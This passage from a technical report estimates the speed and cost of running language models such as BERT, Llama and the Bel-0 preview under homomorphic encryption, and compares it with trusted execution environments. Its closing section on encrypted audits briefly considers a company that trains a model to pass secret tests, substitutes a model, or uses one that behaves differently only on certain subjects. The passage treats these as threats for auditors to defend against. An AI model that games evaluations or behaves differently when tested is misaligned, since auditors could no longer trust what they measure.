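However, the nonlinear functions also cause most of the bootstrapping. In each layer of MOAI's BERT, the six matrix products use one level each, while softmax, GELU and the two normalisations use 57 levels between them. Powerformer retrains BERT with simpler substitutes for softmax and normalisation. It takes 345 seconds on an A100, compared with THOR's 602, and about 90% of the time saved comes from less bootstrapping.

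Matrix products take a larger share of the running time in larger models. Doubling a model's width roughly quadruples the number of weights but only doubles the number of values to bootstrap. Cerium needs 997 bootstraps for BERT-base and 5,890 for Llama-3-8B, about six times as many, although Llama has over 70 times as many parameters. At 14.5 milliseconds each on one B200, the bootstraps would account for about half of BERT's running time but only a third of Llama's.

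The 64% for weight products in the table is unusually high because of the slow encoding. Without the slow encoding, weight products would take about a third of the time. Simpler nonlinear functions would therefore still help a model like Llama-3-8B, but less than they help BERT.

### Running times

The table below lists results for complete models. The results for Sylph, a later version of the Llama implementation in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, come from You et al. All figures except MOAI's are for a single request.

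| Task | System | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | THOR | 1 A100 | 602 s |
| | MOAI | 1 H200 | 141 s, amortised over 256 texts |
| | Cerium | 1 A100 | 66.1 s |
| | TurboFHE | 1 A100 | 24.6 s |
| | Cerium | 8 B200s | 8.8 s |
| | TurboFHE | 8 H100s | 4.94 s |
| Llama-3-8B prefill, 128 encrypted tokens | Cerium | 1 H100 | 370 s |
| | Themis | 1 H100 | 366 s |
| | TurboFHE | 1 H100 | 94.5 s |
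| | Cerium | 8 B200s | 43 s |
| | TurboFHE | 8 H100s | 25.3 s |
| | TurboFHE | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| | Sylph | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 20 s |
| Llama-2-7B prefill, last 128 tokens encrypted | *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s |
| Llama-2-7B, each output token | *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* | 8 RTX 4090s | 33 s |
| Llama-3-8B, each output token | Cachemir | 1 A100 | 97 s |

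The researchers estimated the last three times by timing one layer and multiplying by 32. Themis instead ran all 32 layers in sequence.

Without encryption, Llama-3-8B prefill takes about 0.03 seconds on one H100, according to Jayashankar and colleagues. TurboFHE takes 94.5 seconds on the same type of GPU, about 3,000 times as long.

Some papers quote Cerium's Llama-3-8B prefill times as 134 seconds on B200s and 295 seconds on H100s, which come from an earlier version of the Cerium paper. The version published at the SOSP conference in 2026 reports 43 and 62 seconds, respectively, with eight GPUs, but does not explain the improvement.

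Slides for a 2026 talk on *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* at FHE.org, a conference on homomorphic encryption, list much faster generation times, 15 seconds to the first token and one second between tokens on eight RTX 5090s. It is unclear from the slides whether these figures, which appear under the heading "Result", are measurements or projections. The 15 seconds are plausible, since Sylph takes 20 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000s.

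One second per token is harder to believe, because it leaves 31 milliseconds for each of the 32 layers. The fastest bootstrap that You and colleagues report on RTX 5090s takes 15.1 milliseconds, and the January 2026 paper describes two successive bootstraps in the first stage of each layer alone. At that speed, those two would take 30.2 milliseconds. The system would need much faster bootstraps, or far fewer of them, to produce a token every second.

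### Better algorithms, better GPU code and more GPUs

Moving from CPUs to GPUs brought the largest single speedup. In *EncryptedLLM*, De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-2 on encrypted data over 200 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU. Cachemir's speedup was 158-fold.

Better GPU code then made inference much faster on the same hardware. TurboFHE runs THOR's own BERT program, so its 24.5-fold speedup on one A100, from 602 to 24.6 seconds, did not come from a new encrypted algorithm. Cerium's tests on one B200 show where such gains can come from. BERT-base took 266 seconds with uncompressed weights, 82 seconds with compressed ones, and 33 seconds once the program reused memory instead of repeatedly allocating it. Launching thousands of small GPU operations as a single unit helped cut the time to 28 seconds.

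A better algorithm can make encrypted inference several times as fast. When You and colleagues ran Cerium's algorithm for Llama-3-8B on one H100, a layer took about 10.6 seconds with either Cerium's GPU code or TurboFHE's, which comes to about 340 seconds for 32 layers. With Sylph's algorithm, TurboFHE takes 94.5 seconds, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Themis's 4.5-fold gain over its THOR-style baseline also comes mainly from a better algorithm.

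Adding GPUs helps less. Across four types of GPU, using eight instead of one makes TurboFHE's Llama-3-8B prefill 3.7 to 4.0 times as fast. Bootstraps in softmax and normalisation often depend on each other's results, so different GPUs cannot run them at the same time. Splitting a single bootstrap between GPUs helps only a little because the GPUs have to exchange data. On RTX 4090s, which have slow connections, TurboFHE's planner runs each bootstrap on one GPU because splitting it would take longer. Large matrix products are easier to split, because each GPU can compute only its share of the rotations and partial sums, but the GPUs then have to combine the partial sums. You et al. found that dividing the work more finely adds enough computation and data transfer to cancel most of the time saved.

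If 15% of the work has to run on one GPU and the rest divides perfectly, eight GPUs are 3.9 times as fast as one, and even an unlimited number would be less than seven times as fast. Generation is harder to divide than prefill because the server processes only one token at a time. In the Llama-2-7B implementation, going from four to eight GPUs makes prefill 1.7 times as fast but generation only 1.15 times as fast.

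Cerium's algorithm scales better, with a speed-up of 5.6 to 6.3 times on eight GPUs, but it requires more computation. On eight H100s it would take about 55 seconds with TurboFHE's code, compared with 25.3 seconds for Sylph's algorithm.

Splitting a request over several GPUs also uses more total GPU time. Eight H100s take 25.3 seconds to answer a request, or 202 GPU-seconds, while a single H100 takes 94.5 seconds. A provider with a long queue could therefore answer about twice as many requests by giving each GPU its own request, but each answer would take nearly four times as long to compute.

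## Whether the slowdown permits use with frontier models

The fastest fully encrypted language model so far is Bel-0, which the Belgian company Belfort released as a research preview on 30 November 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B with its original weights in CKKS on eight B200 GPUs. The server chooses each token under encryption, so the client only has to encrypt the prompt and decrypt the answer.

*Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first token arrives after 4.8 seconds and later ones at 1.7 per second. Across 1,000 prompts and 304,061 tokens, Bel-0 produced a different token from the plaintext model in 0.028% of cases, or about 85 times. At that rate, a 300-token answer has about an 8% chance of containing a changed token, and a 10,000-token answer would contain about three.

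According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, a prompt to the preview can have at most 128 tokens, roughly 100 English words, and the prompt and answer together can have at most 513. The server handles one request at a time and keeps no history, so a follow-up question starts without the earlier exchange as context.

Each secret key also needs its own evaluation keys, which take up about 45 GB. To avoid storing a set for every user, Belfort gave all users of the preview the same secret key and published the seed that generates it. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext can decrypt it, so the preview is suitable only for test data. Testers have run the system with their own keys, but generating them takes about an hour, and uploading 45 GB takes another hour at 100 megabits per second. After that, a 100-token answer requires only about 1.4 MB of traffic.

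De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, describes Bel-0 as more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes and quotes Belfort's technical chief, who calls it the first system to pass one token per second. The technical chief's claim seems to be right for a fully encrypted model. The only close rival is a system in the slides for *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, which is listed at one second between tokens, but that figure may be a projection, and the system encrypts only the last 128 tokens of the prompt. The factor of 20 is less certain. It is based on a comparison with Sylph, which runs at 0.083 tokens per second. If the slides report a measurement, Bel-0 is only 1.7 times as fast as the best academic system.

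Bel-0 also makes the figure in the slides easier to believe. At its speed, each of the 32 layers takes about 18 milliseconds, less than the 31 milliseconds that looked doubtful for the academic system. Jayashankar and colleagues report a bootstrap of 7.5 milliseconds, so two bootstraps would fit within the time for each layer.

### How much more it costs

Faisal reports that Bel-0 runs about 70 times slower than the same model on unencrypted data, which implies about 120 tokens per second for the unencrypted version. This slowdown is small for the field. TurboFHE's prefill for Llama-3-8B takes about 3,000 times as long as plaintext prefill, and *SoK*, a survey of encrypted language models by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), puts the slowdown at roughly four orders of magnitude.

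Much of the difference comes from the baseline. When a plaintext model generates text for a single user, the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle. Providers fill the idle time by serving many users at once, which greatly reduces the GPU time per token. Encrypted inference probably leaves much less idle capacity, so comparing the two for a single user understates the slowdown.

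The reported costs conflict. Faisal says Bel-0 costs more than 600 times as much as an ordinary model, but gives 2,800 tokens per dollar for Bel-0 and 5.6 million for plaintext, which is a factor of 2,000. The 600 may come from comparing the models when each serves a single user. If the plaintext model ran on one B200, Bel-0 used eight times as many GPUs for 70 times as long, which would cost 560 times as much.

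Neither factor describes the preview as it runs today, because the 2,800 tokens per dollar are Belfort's estimate for several users sharing one B200, a setup the company plans to offer in 2027. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a B200 at $1.73 an hour for a large cloud company that owns it. The preview's eight B200s would then cost $13.84 an hour. Bel-0 generates 6,120 tokens an hour on them, or about 440 per dollar.

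| Comparison | Bel-0 | Plaintext | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed for one user | 1.7 tokens/s | about 120 tokens/s | 70 |
| Cost if users share a GPU (estimate) | 2,800 tokens per dollar | 5.6 million tokens per dollar | 2,000 |
| Cost of the preview | about 440 tokens per dollar | 5.6 million tokens per dollar | about 12,700 |

Anyone renting the GPUs would pay more. At twice the price, the preview would generate only about 220 tokens per dollar.

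The plaintext figure also looks low. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running Llama 3.3 70B, a model nine times as large, on a B200 at seven cents per million tokens, counting both input and output, when each user receives 53 tokens per second. That is 14 million tokens per dollar, so the true ratios against a well-run plaintext service are probably higher.

These prices rule out a mass service. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI providers, processes about 25 trillion tokens a day. At 2,800 tokens per dollar, the daily bill would be about $9 billion for a model with only 8 billion parameters. Bel-0 processes a full prompt about 16 times as fast as it generates output, but even if all 25 trillion tokens were input, the bill would exceed $500 million a day. The evaluation keys of a million users would also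 take up 45 petabytes.

### Larger models and longer answers

The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*. Nobody has published a fully encrypted run of a model near that size, so any estimate has to start from Bel-0.

Bootstrapping work grows with the model's width times its number of layers, which gives a low estimate, and the work of multiplying by weights grows with the number of parameters, which gives a high one. Llama 70B is twice as wide as the 8B model and has 80 layers instead of 32, so it needs five to nine times as much work. A model with a trillion parameters that is five times as wide and five times as deep as the 8B model would need 25 to 125 times as much. The table assumes eight B200s with enough memory, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) and no slowdown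 as the text gets longer.

| Model | Time per token | 10,000-token answer | Cost at 440 tokens per dollar for 8B | Cost at 2,800 tokens per dollar for 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 s | 1.6 hours | $23 | $3.60 |
| Llama 70B | 3–5 s | 8–14 hours | $110–200 | $18–31 |
| Dense model, 1 trillion | 15–74 s | 1.7–8.5 days | $570–2,800 | $90–450 |

Models that reason at length before answering often produce 10,000 tokens or more. Encrypted inference would have to become 300 to 1,500 times faster to generate 20 tokens per second with the trillion-parameter model.

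The assumption about memory is optimistic. Cerium's compressed weights for Llama-3-8B take 982 GB, so the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take over 120 TB at the same size per parameter. Holding them all in GPU memory would require nearly 700 B200s, unless the server kept loading weights from slower memory.

Longer texts take more memory and time. With Llama-3-8B, each user's encrypted key-value cache in Cachemir would grow from 17 GB at 1,024 tokens to about 1.7 TB at 100,000. The products in attention take about 5% of Cachemir's time with a sequence of up to 512 tokens. That time grows in proportion to the length, so the products would roughly double the total time per token at 10,000 tokens and multiply it by about ten at 100,000. Softmax also slows down, because the scores from the model's 32 attention heads fill a ciphertext for every 1,024 tokens, and each ciphertext needs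 its own bootstraps.

The Llama-2-7B system encrypts only the end of the prompt because its designers consider it impractical to encrypt everything. The user therefore has to decide in advance which parts are harmless. In an example from the designers' slides, a user looking for tea shops in Taipei discusses preferences unencrypted, and encryption starts with the message that gives the street and the time of the visit.

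### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which split part of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token. A model with a trillion parameters might use only 32 billion for any one token, so running it takes about as much computation as running a much smaller dense model.

Under encryption, most of this saving disappears. The router's choice depends on the user's text, so it is encrypted too, and the server cannot use it to skip experts. The server can instead run every expert and multiply each output by an encrypted number, which is zero for the experts that the router did not choose. This takes as much computation as a dense model with a trillion parameters, about 30 times what the plaintext version needs. Finding the highest router scores also requires slow encrypted comparisons.

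The client could decrypt the router's scores and tell the server which experts to run. This restores the saving but requires a round trip in every layer. The server also learns which experts the text activates, which may reveal something about the text's subject.

When the server reads a prompt, it could instead give every expert the same fixed number of places, so that the workload reveals nothing. If the prompt has 128 tokens and each uses eight of 256 experts, an expert receives four tokens on average, and eight places would often be enough. However, the server has to move encrypted tokens into those places without knowing where each one goes, which takes further multiplications between ciphertexts. If an expert's places are full, any other token assigned to it has to go without that expert. Fixed places do not help with generation, where there is only one token at a time and it might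 need any expert.

### Custom models and chips

Belfort expects to close much of the gap by designing the model and the hardware for encryption. Its next model, Bel-1, is due in 2027 with 27 billion parameters in fewer and wider layers. Wider layers add weights faster than they add bootstraps, and fewer layers mean fewer steps that must run one after another. Bel-2 is to have 70 billion parameters. Belfort is also developing its own chip with money from the European Innovation Council, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

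De Poorter writes that by 2029 this hardware should make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house. That is much easier than matching the price of an ordinary cloud service, because a company's own GPUs are often idle. A B200 that serves one user at 120 tokens per second for 5% of the day generates about 12,500 tokens per dollar, only four to five times as many as Belfort's estimate for Bel-0. But an 8B model runs on much cheaper hardware than a B200, so the argument is stronger for models that need expensive machines.

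Dedicated chips alone probably can't reduce the overhead much. Jayashankar and colleagues found that, on small models, Cerium running on GPUs matches the speed of CraterLake, a dedicated chip design. ARK, another design, is 2.3 times as fast as Cerium, and Cinnamon, which combines several chips, is 4.4 times as fast. The researchers count these results in favour of GPUs, which anyone can buy, since the dedicated chips would be costly to manufacture. If Cinnamon cost as much as the GPUs it replaced, it would cut the 2,000-fold overhead only to about 450-fold.

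Software has improved faster than that. Better GPU code alone accounts for TurboFHE's 24.5-fold gain over THOR, though nobody knows how many more such gains remain.

### The cheaper alternative

Trusted execution environments already protect prompts with almost no overhead. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system that runs the model inside protected cloud hardware with an overhead of about 1%. Anthropic's paper favours the same approach and states that homomorphic encryption is not yet mature enough for the scale and performance AI inference requires. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference of this kind.

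The protection is weaker, because the hardware decrypts the prompt before the model processes it. In Hazy Research's threat model, the cloud provider and data centre operators are untrusted, but they could still read the data by deliberately breaking the hardware or software security.

Two incidents in November 2026 show that this protection can fail without any flaw in the chip. Phala, which uses only trusted execution environments, had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and an attacker got in through its monitoring dashboard. At another provider, NEAR AI, the model-serving software inside the protected machine had an administrative route with no password. An attacker reached it through a second bug and ran malicious code. Miller adds that four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed a flaw in the encryption of a third service, Venice.

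None of these attacks would reveal a prompt under homomorphic encryption, because the server never has the key. An attacker could still steal the prompt from the user's device, and the server's operator can still see when a request arrives, where it comes from and how large it is.

Trusted execution environments are faster than homomorphic encryption and, unlike it, can certify which code is running. Belfort acknowledges this limit of homomorphic encryption but points out that ordinary cloud services offer no such proof either. A provider could offer both encryption and certification by running encrypted inference inside a trusted execution environment. If an attacker broke into the environment, the user could no longer be sure which model was running, but the prompt would stay secret.

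### Small jobs

Encrypted inference is most practical today for models far smaller than Llama, because they remain quick and inexpensive to run even when slowed several thousand times. Kun describes the four examples that Google compiled with HEIR as "small, but nontrivial". The fraud detector takes two seconds, which a bank could probably accept for many payments, and the recommender model takes only about half a second on a GPU.

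Belfort suggests using Bel-0 for work that can run overnight, such as classifying documents, extracting fields or summarising records. It would be fast enough for this, but few documents fit into 128 tokens.

An outside audit is another job that doesn't need immediate answers. Suppose an auditor wants to keep its test prompts secret from a company that could otherwise train its model to pass them. The company runs the model on the encrypted prompts, and the auditor needs one million output tokens.

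A million-token audit with a model like Llama 3.1 8B would take 6.8 days at 1.7 tokens per second and cost about $2,260 for eight B200s. If Belfort's estimate for shared GPUs is right, the cost would fall to $357, but a single B200 would need about 8.6 days. Bel-0's present limits would require the auditor to split the work into at least 2,600 requests, and waiting for the first token of each would add about three and a half hours. The same million tokens would cost about 18 cents in plaintext, but a few hundred or a few thousand dollars is not much for an audit.

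For a dense model with a trillion parameters, the estimates above give $9,000 to $45,000 at the shared price and $57,000 to $283,000 at the preview's. Test prompts are independent, so the company could spread them over many machines and finish within days. This might be affordable for an important audit. But a million tokens is only 100 answers of 10,000 tokens each, and tests in which a model works through a long task with tools would need far more. The company would also first have to build an encrypted version of its model, with polynomials and packing fitted to it.

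The auditor would have to watch for leaks that encryption does not prevent. For example, the server can see how many tokens it generates, and a refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer, so the company could guess which prompts the model refused. Asking for the same number of tokens every time would hide the difference in length but require more computation.

The auditor also needs some assurance that the company ran the right model. As a partial check, the auditor can mix harmless prompts in with the secret ones and send the same harmless prompts to the company's ordinary service from an anonymous account. The company cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt under encryption, so if it substitutes a different model for encrypted requests, its answers to the harmless prompts will change too. With a token error rate as low as Bel-0's and random sampling switched off, most short answers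 should match exactly if the model is the same. A company could still cheat by using a model that behaves differently only on certain subjects.

If someone other than the company hosts the model, the weights need encryption as well. Multiplying by the weights would then take about four times as long, because it would mean multiplying two ciphertexts, as attention already does. These multiplications take about a third of the time in a well-optimised Llama-3-8B, so the total time would roughly double. Storage would be a bigger problem. Eight billion weights would fill about 245,000 of Cachemir's ciphertexts, or 2.3 TB at level 13, and a trillion weights would need about 290 TB. Cerium's compression could not reduce this, because it depends on repeated values that encryption hides. The company and the auditor would also need a joint key that neither could use alone, since an auditor with the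 whole key could decrypt the weights.
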